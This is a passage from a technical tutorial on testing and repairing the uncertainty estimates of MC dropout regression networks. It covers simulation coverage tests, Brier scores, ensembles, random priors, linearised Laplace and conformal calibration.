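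Log-likelihood has a different fault, since it also rewards accurate means. Sluijterman compared two methods for estimating a Gaussian distribution from a sample. The first had a good mean but a standard deviation 10% too small. The second had a mean 5% too high and a standard deviation that allowed for that error. The first had a slightly better log-likelihood (−3.109 against −3.110), but its 68% intervals contained only 57% of new values, against 67% for the second.

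The same ambiguity affects the original evidence for MC dropout. Gal and Ghahramani reported log-likelihoods as good as or better than those of two earlier methods on all ten benchmark datasets. But dropout also had the lowest prediction error on nine of them, so its higher log-likelihoods may have come from more accurate mean predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

### Procedure

1. Choose a true function and a noise level. A formula gives full control. For something more realistic, Sluijterman and colleagues train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on a real dataset and treat its predictions as the true function. A second forest, trained on the squared errors of the first, supplies the noise variance at each input.
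2. Fix the training inputs, so that any gap stays in the same place, and choose test inputs among the data, in the gap and beyond the range.
3. Draw new training targets by adding fresh noise to the true function.
4. Train a network from new random starting weights and compute both intervals at every test input. If users would tune the dropout rate and noise setting on their own data, repeat the tuning here too.
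5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 100 times.
6. At each test input, record the coverage of both intervals, their average widths and the average prediction.

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) adds two rules. The program should set its random seed once, at the start, because resetting it inside the loop can produce repeated or overlapping datasets. Every method in a comparison should also train on the same simulated datasets, so that an unusual dataset affects them all.

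Measured coverage has a sampling error of its own. If the true coverage is $c$, its standard error over $J$ datasets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{J}} .$$

With 100 datasets, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points at 95% coverage and 4 points at 80%. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, its measured coverage will fall between about 91% and 99% at most inputs and outside that range at a few. Morris and colleagues calculate that reducing the standard error to half a point at 95% coverage takes 1,900 datasets. A hundred is plenty to detect the failures in the experiments below, where coverage is often wrong by tens of points.

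To summarise coverage over $n$ inputs, Sluijterman and colleagues use a Brier score, the mean squared difference from the target level $1-\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c(x_i) - (1-\alpha)\big)^2 .$$

The mean squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target coverage equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of the coverage across inputs, so errors at different inputs can't cancel. An interval with 100% coverage on half the inputs and 80% on the other half scores 0.01, although its average coverage matches the 90% target.

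Sampling error adds to the score, so with 100 datasets a perfect 80% confidence interval scores about 0.0016 instead of 0. Intervals that are too narrow can also raise the score much more than intervals that are too wide. An 80% interval scores 0.64 if it never contains the true value, but only 0.04 if it always does. A tester should therefore also report the average width, and should not pool inputs in gaps with inputs among the data.

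To check how closely dropout approximates exact inference, a tester should draw a new function from the matched prior, and new noise, for each dataset, because exact inference guarantees coverage only on average over the prior. Exact 95% intervals then have 95% coverage at every input, including those in the gap, so any shortfall larger than the sampling error comes from the approximation.

### The 2021 dropout experiments

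Sluijterman and colleagues compared MC dropout, using 100 passes, with a simple bootstrap of 50 networks. The true function was $(2x-1)^3$ for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first experiment, they drew 1,000 training points with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated the whole experiment 100 times.

The prediction intervals of both methods had close to the right average coverage in every repetition, but the confidence intervals did not. At some inputs the 80% confidence intervals contained the true function in all 100 repetitions, and at others they almost never did. The prediction intervals were still fairly accurate at most individual inputs, so even checking how often they contained the observations at each input would not have revealed the problem.

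In the second experiment the noise standard deviation was $0.1 + x^2$, which rises from 0.1 in the middle to 0.35 at the ends, although both methods assume constant noise. The 90% prediction intervals gave:

| | Average coverage | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 86% | 0.011 |
| MC dropout | 83% | 0.005 |

The bootstrap does better than dropout on average coverage but worse on the Brier score. Dropout's average shortfall of 7 points accounts for nearly all of its Brier score ($0.07^2 = 0.0049$), so its coverage must have been almost the same at every input. This is odd because dropout's noise estimate is constant, while the actual noise was larger at the ends. Only the dropout width can make its prediction interval vary with the input, and that width was probably larger at the ends too. If so, dropout scored well because its epistemic estimate happened to be larger where the noise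 was larger. This can be detected only from the coverage of the true function, not from the Brier score for observations.

The third experiment tested sparse data. The training set had 250 points, mostly in two groups around −0.4 and 0.3, with few near 0. On a single dataset, the 80% prediction intervals contained 83.1% of test observations for dropout and 86.8% for the bootstrap, so a tester would have preferred dropout for being closer to 80%. But the bootstrap's confidence intervals widened near 0 and narrowed at the groups, as they should, while dropout's narrowed near 0 and widened at the groups. Over 100 repetitions, both methods had reasonable average coverage of observations, but dropout's confidence intervals were inaccurate between −0.2 and 0.1.

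The lower limit on the dropout width is a likely explanation. It is proportional to the distance between the output and the output offset. This function is far below its average at one group, far above it at the other, and crosses it in the sparse region between them. If the offset is close to the average, the limit is lowest in that region.

For the last experiment, they simulated targets from forests fitted to the Boston house-price data. They trained on 366 houses and computed 80% intervals for 100 others:

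| | Confidence interval: score | Confidence interval: width | Prediction interval: score | Prediction interval: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.147 | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.796 |
| MC dropout | 0.042 | 0.884 | 0.029 | 0.979 |

The two methods had similar scores for prediction intervals but divided the uncertainty very differently. Based on the squared interval widths, epistemic uncertainty made up roughly 82% of the predictive variance for dropout and roughly 23% for the bootstrap. The bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the truth too rarely and dropout's too often. Dropout's score of 0.042 was better, but this means little because an interval wide enough to contain the truth every time would have scored 0.04.

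### Concrete Dropout and ensembles

In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) applied the procedure to 100 simulated versions of each of eight benchmark datasets. All networks had three hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 ReLU units. The methods included Concrete Dropout, a deep ensemble of five networks, and their own bootstrapped deep ensemble.

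A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so its spread leaves out the effect of noise in the targets. The bootstrapped version adds this effect by simulating new targets from each network's own predictions, repeating the last 30% of training on them and measuring how far the predictions move. On simulations from a dataset of protein structures, noise in the targets caused most of the variation between networks when there were fewer than 5,000 training points.

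These are the Brier scores for 80% intervals, with the datasets in order of size:

| Dataset (points) | Confidence: Concrete Dropout | Confidence: deep ensemble | Confidence: bootstrapped ensemble | Prediction: Concrete Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| Boston (506) | 0.078 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| Energy (768) | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.0059 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 0.15 | 0.082 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
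| Wine (1,599) | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.0089 | 0.062 |
| Kin8nm (8,192) | 0.51 | 0.0063 | 0.0078 | 0.031 |
| Power (9,568) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0.0021 |
| Naval (11,934) | 0.30 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.0011 |

On Naval, Concrete Dropout had the best prediction intervals of all the methods tested, so it would have ranked first in a benchmark that checks only observations. The coverage of its prediction intervals was typically off by about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.0011), but the coverage of its confidence intervals was off by about 55 points.

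Concrete Dropout's confidence intervals matched or beat the bootstrapped ensemble's on the three smallest datasets and were far worse on the other five. On Yacht they were nearly three times as wide as the bootstrapped ensemble's (7.3 against 2.7). On Kin8nm they were about a sixth as wide as the deep ensemble's (0.024 against 0.14), which had close to the right coverage. This fits the earlier calculation, in which Concrete Dropout's intervals were too wide for small samples and far too narrow for large ones. The datasets differ in more than size, so running the growing-sample test on one of them would give stronger evidence.

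The bootstrapped ensemble had better confidence intervals than the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight datasets, but its coverage was poor at some inputs, where its predictions were consistently too high or too low.

### Separating bias from width

Coverage can be low because the interval is too narrow or because it is centred in the wrong place. To tell these apart, Morris and colleagues propose bias-eliminated coverage, which measures how often the interval contains the average prediction over all the datasets instead of the true function. In the earlier example of a prediction that is 0.3 too high with a standard deviation of 0.1, ordinary coverage is about 16% but bias-eliminated coverage is 95%. Widening the interval in that case would hide the bias without correcting it. If both figures are low, the interval is too narrow even for the spread of predictions across datasets.

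They also point out that when a constant bias causes undercoverage, more data makes it worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. The tester should therefore repeat the simulation at several training-set sizes.

The same simulations can show directly how wide the interval should be. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from their oscillating function and trained ten networks on each, which gave 200 predictions at every input. The variance of these predictions includes both the effect of the data and the effect of random training. They compared it with MC dropout at a rate of 0.2:

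| Training points | Variance over datasets and retraining | MC dropout variance | Average bias of MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

With five times as much data, the true variance fell by about two thirds and the dropout variance hardly changed. At both dataset sizes, the bias was larger than the dropout width, which was about 0.09. However, the 200 networks were trained without MC dropout, and dropout changes how much a network varies from one dataset to the next. An exact comparison would require retraining the dropout network on every dataset.

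### Costs and limits

Retraining takes most of the computation. For a dropout network that takes five minutes to train, 100 datasets take a little over eight hours and 1,900 take almost a week, before any tuning. Ensembles take more computation, and each of the 2021 experiments required 5,000 networks for the bootstrap alone. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) uses repeated coverage tests in particle physics and describes them as computationally demanding, but notes that they serve only to validate the method. A user who applies the method afterwards doesn't have to repeat them.

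The results hold only for the simulated function, noise and training inputs, and the choice of function can matter a lot. When Sluijterman and colleagues simulated Boston prices from a neural network instead of a forest, the deep ensemble's score for 90% confidence intervals improved from about 0.10 to 0.031. They suggest the task was easier because the network that generated the data had the same design as the networks trained on it. A forest is harder to fit because its predictions change in steps, which a small ReLU network can only approximate.

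Testing on a single function is particularly unreliable outside the range of the data. A forest's predictions are constant there, so a network that happens to level off will have high coverage however narrow its intervals are. Sluijterman and colleagues discourage using confidence intervals to recognise unfamiliar inputs at all, because the assumptions behind the intervals fail where there is little data. A tester who still needs to know how the width behaves there should simulate several functions that agree within the training range but differ outside it, and report the coverage for each.

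Part of the test can be done on real data if the dataset is very large. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets of 12,067 trips and trained five networks on each. The variation between the networks shows how wide the interval should be for a training set of that size, but not whether the predictions are biased, because the true function is unknown.

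## Changing the network after a failed test, and testing again

A failed test shows which behaviour the dropout width lacks, which narrows the possible remedies. Changing a setting fixes some faults, but those caused by the dropout approximation itself require a different method.

| Failure | First change | If the fault remains | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width too large among dense data | Lower dropout rate or wider last hidden layer | Linearised Laplace or a deep ensemble | Dense data, then gap and out of range |
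| Width doesn't narrow as data is added | Concrete Dropout, with its coefficients reset for each sample size | Random priors or linearised Laplace | Growing and duplicated samples, then out of range |
| Width doesn't rise in a gap | Second hidden layer, no dropout on the inputs | Linearised Laplace or random priors | Gap, with the clusters in several positions |
| Width rises too little beyond the data | Fixed dropout rate, if a learned one has collapsed | Deep ensemble or random priors | Out of range, then dense data |
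| Wrong average coverage of new observations | Better noise estimate | Conformal calibration | Coverage at each input |

The last column includes tests the network may already have passed, because fixing one fault can cause another. A tester who tries many settings should also run the final check on a new function with new starting weights, because a network tuned on one gap may work only for that gap.

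### Settings to try first

With one hidden layer and fixed weights, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 nearly doubles the width of the uncertainty band at every input, so a flat band stays flat. Retraining at the new rate is unlikely to create a peak in the gap, because it doesn't change what the training objective rewards.

**Layers with dropout.** Moving dropout from the last hidden layer to an earlier one removes the lower limit on the width of the uncertainty estimate, because the later layers can learn to compensate for the missing units. Removing dropout from the inputs lets the network fit two clusters with different targets more closely.

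Adding an offset to the last layer can make a network pass a shift test it had failed, but it can also make the width of the uncertainty estimate collapse, so the tester should repeat the dense-data test as well as the shift test.

Enlarging the last hidden layer from 256 to 1,024 units halves the lower limit, from 0.041 to 0.020 in the earlier example. It can also halve the width of the uncertainty band in a gap in the training data, where the band may already have been too narrow.

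**Training length.** People usually decide how long to train a network by its loss on held-out data, but that loss is a poor guide to the width of the uncertainty estimates. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, trained dropout networks on a toy regression problem. The loss levelled off at around 500 epochs and showed no overfitting until 10,000, so it gave no basis for choosing a stopping point in between. A tester should record the width at a few fixed inputs during training and see whether it settles.

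### Why studies disagree about sensitivity

Nemani and colleagues mapped the uncertainty for different dropout rates, numbers of epochs and network sizes. They describe the maps as "highly inconsistent" and call MC dropout unstable for this reason. The evidence is visual, and different starting weights can also change a network's predictions, so anyone repeating the experiment should train several networks at each setting.

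Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 on three image-classification tasks, with ten networks at each rate, and scored how well the uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. The scores hardly changed at moderate rates. On one task they declined gradually from about 0.4, while on the others they held steady up to about 0.7. Weiss and Tonella recommend a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 and advise against raising it just to create more spread.

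The two studies measured different things. Weiss and Tonella wanted a supervisor, a component that rejects a prediction when its uncertainty is above a threshold. For this, the uncertainty only has to rank predictions by error. Suppose two inputs have widths of 0.1 and 0.2 and errors of 0.5 and 1.0. The ranking is perfect, although both widths are five times too small. With fixed weights and one hidden layer, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples both widths without changing the ranking. An interval meant to contain the truth 95% of the time would also triple in width, which would change how often it does so.

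Ranking inputs by uncertainty isn't always easy, though. If the uncertainty estimate is no wider in a gap between clusters of training data than at the clusters, it also ranks the inputs wrongly, but the test can only show this if it includes inputs from the gap. Weiss and Tonella included corrupted images, so their result covers some unfamiliar inputs, but not a gap in a regression problem.

### Searching for a stable region of settings

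Amouzou and Lee (2026), in *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification*, look for a whole region of settings that works, instead of one best combination. Their problem is spatial prediction, such as estimating temperature between measured locations. They vary the weight decay, the dropout rate and the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean. The search works as follows:

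1. Train a network for every pair of weight decay and dropout rate on a grid, and compute its intervals with each multiplier.
2. Score every combination on held-out data. The score $S$ penalises both wide intervals and missed observations, so lower is better.
3. Fit a conventional Bayesian spatial model and compute its score as a baseline.
4. Treat the whole space of settings as one box $C$. Find the fraction $w(C)$ of its combinations that beat the baseline and the average score $\bar{S}(C)$, then compute
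$$O(C) = w(C) + 1 - \bar{S}(C).$$
5. Halve the box along each dimension and repeat for the smaller boxes. Stop dividing a branch once several generations in a row have brought little improvement.
6. Return the boxes with the highest $O$.

The search was tested on 100 simulated datasets, each with 20,000 training locations and 5,000 test locations. The best results came from networks that also learned a noise variance for each input. In 11 of 12 experimental conditions, the stable dropout rates were between 0.10 and 0.15, and in the twelfth they were between 0.10 and 0.25. The multiplier for these networks was always between 1.56 and 2.12, close to the usual 1.96. Coverage of new observations was 95% to 99%, against a target of 95%. Networks without a noise term often needed much larger multipliers.

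The stable dropout rates are at the bottom of the grid, which started at 0.1, so lower rates might have worked just as well. The weight decay was much less tightly constrained. In one condition, its stable range ran from $10^{-10}$ to about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a factor of more than 30,000.

The score averages over prediction intervals at test locations from the same area as the training locations. Like average coverage, it can't reveal that the dropout width fails to rise in a gap or is too small. A user who wants a stable dropout width could run the same search with a score based on the overconfidence ratio at the data, in the gap and beyond the range of the data.

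The search also needs every network on the grid before it starts, so the saving comes from reusing the region on later datasets. Amouzou and Lee did this with satellite measurements of land temperature. With the settings from a similar simulation, the networks with learned noise gave intervals less than half as wide as the baseline's that still contained about 99% of held-out observations. The baseline's intervals contained almost 100%, so the baseline was easy to beat in this case.

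### Deep ensembles

If no setting gives the width the right shape, the simplest replacement is a deep ensemble:

1. Choose one architecture and create $K$ networks with different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on the whole dataset, with dropout off at prediction time.
3. At an input $x$, take the average of the $K$ predictions as the mean and their standard deviation as the epistemic width.
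4. For a prediction interval, have each network also output a noise variance, and add the average of these to the squared width.

Training pushes all the networks towards the same values at the data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. The width is therefore usually small among the data and larger away from them, and dropped units don't set a lower limit on it. How much it grows depends on how differently the networks happen to generalise. In the pendulum experiment, the ensemble's uncertainty grew only slightly while its errors grew quickly. Other ensembles have lost their uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, for some arrangements of the clusters.

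An ordinary ensemble with fixed weight decay also fails the duplicated-sample test, for the same reason as dropout. If a network starts from the same weights and takes the same steps on the full dataset, it ends at the same weights whether or not the samples are duplicated. New observations can narrow the ensemble's spread, but that spread leaves out the effect of noise in the targets, which bootstrapped ensembles add back.

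Training $K$ networks takes about $K$ times as much computation as training one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks. The sampling-error formula used for dropout passes still gives a standard error of about 24% for a width estimated from ten networks, and about 35% for one from five. Averaging over many inputs reduces this error less than it does with dropout, because the same few networks produce the width at every input.

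### Ensembles with random priors

Osband and colleagues found a weakness in ensembles that is easy to miss on ordinary regression data. If every target is zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including at inputs far from the data. Their remedy is to add a different random function to each network and never train it:

1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and freeze it. This is the prior function.
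2. Make a noisy copy of the dataset, either by adding fresh noise to every target or by resampling the observations.
3. Create a trainable network $f_k$ with its own random starting weights.
4. Train $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the noisy copy.
5. Repeat for $k = 1, \dots, K$, and take the standard deviation of the $K$ sums as the width.

At the training points, each $f_k$ learns to cancel its own prior function, so the sums agree. Away from those points, training doesn't force $f_k$ to cancel the prior function exactly, so the sums spread out.

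For a linear model this gives exact samples from the posterior. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $v$. Draw prior weights $\tilde\theta$ and noisy targets $\tilde y_i$, then find the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The sum $\tilde\theta + \theta$ is one posterior sample. The case of a single weight, with every observation at $x = 1$, shows why. Setting the derivative to zero gives

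$$\tilde\theta + \theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i + (\sigma^2/v)\,\tilde\theta}{N + \sigma^2/v}.$$

The added noise contributes $N\sigma^2$ to the variance of the numerator, and the random prior contributes $\sigma^4/v$. Dividing their sum by the squared denominator leaves $\sigma^2/(N + \sigma^2/v)$, which is the exact posterior variance. With $\sigma = v = 1$, the standard deviations are:

| Observations | Exact posterior | Noise and random prior | Noise only | Random prior only |
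|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

The width comes from the random prior where there are no data, and mostly from the noise where data are plentiful. Some implementers leave out the noise to save effort, but this would make the width ten times too small at 100 observations.

The linear version passes all three data-size tests if every copied row gets its own noise. The penalty applies to a sum of squared errors, so a program that averages them has to divide the penalty by $N$.

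In a deep network, the result is no longer exact, and the user must choose a suitable prior function. If $p_k$ is almost straight across a gap, $f_k$ can cancel it there as easily as at the clusters, and the width will barely increase. The prior function should therefore vary over distances no longer than the gap, and by about as much as the user thinks the true function might. The method requires $K$ training runs, like a deep ensemble, plus the memory and running time of $K$ frozen networks.

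### Linearised Laplace

The linearised Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights and then applies exact Bayesian linear regression. Foong, Li and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, with the weight decay that matches the prior.
2. For each training input $x_n$, compute $g(x_n)$, the gradient of the output with respect to every weight.
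3. Compute the covariance matrix
$$C = \Big[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^\top + \mathrm{diag}(1/v_i)\Big]^{-1},$$
where $v_i$ is the prior variance of weight $i$.
4. At a new input $x$, compute the width
$$s(x) = \sqrt{g(x)^\top C\, g(x)} .$$

(The paper has a minus sign in front of the bracket in step 3, which would make the variances negative.) If the model is linear, $g(x)$ is $x$ and $C$ is the exact posterior covariance.

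The formula contains a sum over the data, so using four copies of every observation roughly halves the width where the data determine the prediction well. It also includes the dependence between weights, which is needed for the width to rise in a gap in the data. On a sine wave observed in two clusters, a network with 50 tanh units gave smaller widths at the clusters than between them, as HMC did. The method also avoided disastrous scores on the held-out gaps in real datasets.

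The prediction has to be linearised too. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the real network with them gave error bars so wide that they filled the whole figure. ReLU units caused other problems, probably because the gradient of a ReLU changes abruptly at its kink and so poorly describes the effect of moving the kink. The Laplace results use only tanh units. With these, however, the error bars stop widening far from the data, because the units saturate and the gradient stops changing.

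The calculation requires computing one gradient per training point and inverting a matrix with one row per weight. For a network with one input and 50 hidden units, the matrix has 151 rows. The network in the dense-data test has three layers of 256 units and about 132,000 weights, so its matrix would take 140 gigabytes to store. A user can apply the formula to the last layer alone, but this ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

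### What each replacement supplies

| Behaviour | Deep ensemble | Random priors with data noise | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow among dense data | Usually, sometimes too narrow | Yes, if training fits well | Yes |
| Narrower with more data | Partly, but not with duplicates | Yes, exactly in the linear case | Yes |
| Wider in a gap | Often, but it depends on the positions of the clusters | Yes, if the priors vary enough there | Yes, in small tanh networks |
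| Wider beyond the data | Usually, though often not by enough | Yes, by an amount that depends on the priors | Yes, but tanh networks level off |
| Main cost | $K$ training runs | $K$ training runs and $K$ frozen networks | Inverting a matrix as large as the number of weights |

These entries say what to expect, and the chosen method still has to go through the same tests. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, compared several methods on a two-dimensional regression problem with a hole in the middle. The training inputs formed a ring with a radius between 1.3 and 2.45, and the test covered the empty centre, up to a radius of 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. The score is the amount of information, in nats, that a new observation would give about which of the ten sampled models is right:

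| Method | Empty centre | Ring | Ratio | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 0.7 s |
| Random priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.4 s |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 | 6.9 s |

The scores are in nats and need converting to widths. If the predictions are Gaussian, a score of $B$ corresponds to a width of about $0.3\sqrt{e^{2B}-1}$. The width in the centre is then roughly 0.31 for dropout, 0.42 for random priors and 0.27 for the deep ensemble. This is about 2.5 times the width on the ring for both kinds of ensemble, and 1.7 times for dropout. So dropout was less certain in the centre than the deep ensemble, and its ratio is low because it was too uncertain on the ring.

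A high ratio doesn't make the width correct either. The true function in the centre varies between −1 and 1, and always predicting zero there would give a root mean squared error of about 0.69, so all three widths could be too small. Vashishtha's own method had a ratio of 8.0, but it trains each network on artificial points scattered over the whole square, including the hole, with random targets. These points create the uncertainty in the hole directly, and the user has to know in advance which region to cover.

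Two comparisons from 2025 favour Gaussian processes. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* found that an exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates, and a deep ensemble the second best, when the training data came from the full input space. MC dropout's uncertainty was high, which the paper attributes to noisy gradients during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* says that ensembles rarely match Gaussian processes outside the training sample.

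On a small problem, the reference Gaussian process may be the best replacement. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends plain Gaussian processes for smooth functions with up to 10 or 20 inputs, and typically uses them with up to about 1,000 points. Their training time grows with the cube of the number of points, so larger problems need other methods.

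Published timings can mislead because they depend on what the user already has. The times in *Ribbon* (2026) leave out the training of the first network, so the time for MC dropout covers only its passes, while the time for an ensemble includes training every additional network. This comparison is fair for someone who already has a trained dropout network and is considering a switch, but it leaves out manual searches for good dropout settings, which may take much longer than the passes.

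### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration keeps the trained network and adjusts its intervals until they have the right average coverage. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, describe a general procedure that works with dropout, ensembles and other methods. With an error scaled by the width, the steps are:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration points that the network doesn't train on.
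2. At each one, divide the absolute error of the mean prediction by the predicted standard deviation, $|y - m|/s$.
3. Sort these ratios and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. At a new input, use the interval from $m - qs$ to $m + qs$.

The interval contains the new observation with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the errors. This requires only that the calibration and test points be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Time series often violate this condition, so Schweizer and colleagues recalibrate on a sliding window of recent data and aim only for approximately correct coverage.

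*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* adjusts the percentiles of the dropout passes instead of multiplying the interval's width. It widens or narrows the percentile range until the right share of calibration points falls inside. The paper tests this on five public datasets, with 562 training, 188 calibration and 250 test points each time. Uncalibrated 80% intervals contained between 45% and 68% of new observations, and calibrated ones between 77% and 81%.

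A percentile interval can be no wider than the range from the lowest pass to the highest. If the noise is much larger than the dropout width, even that interval will miss too many observations. Multiplying the width avoids this limit but fails if the width is zero at some inputs. Adding a noise variance to $s^2$ prevents that failure.

Neither version gives the width a new shape. Suppose the dropout width is 0.1 everywhere, and errors on new observations have a standard deviation of 0.2 among the data and 1.0 in a gap. All the calibration points come from among the data. To get 95% coverage there, the interval has to extend 3.92 widths either side of the mean instead of 1.96, a correction by a factor of 2:

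| | Among the data | In the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation used, before calibration | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coverage before calibration | 67% | 16% |
| Standard deviation used, after calibration | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coverage after calibration | 95% | 30% |

A test set drawn from the same places as the calibration set would give a perfect result, even though the interval is exactly as flat as before and misses 70% of observations in the gap. The soil study found the same kind of failure on real data outside the training range.

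Adding gap points to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. If a tenth of the calibration and test points came from the gap, calibration would widen the interval everywhere to about 0.68 on either side of the prediction. Average coverage would again be 95%, but coverage would be 99.9% among the training data and about 50% in the gap.

Multiplying the width by 2 halves the overconfidence ratio relative to the reference posterior at every input. Ratios of 0.67 at the clusters and 10 in the gap would become 0.33 and 5. Multiplying by 10 would correct the gap but make the width at the clusters 15 times too large. The network or method therefore has to pass the gap and out-of-range tests before calibration can set the overall scale. After calibration, the tester should repeat the coverage test at individual inputs.
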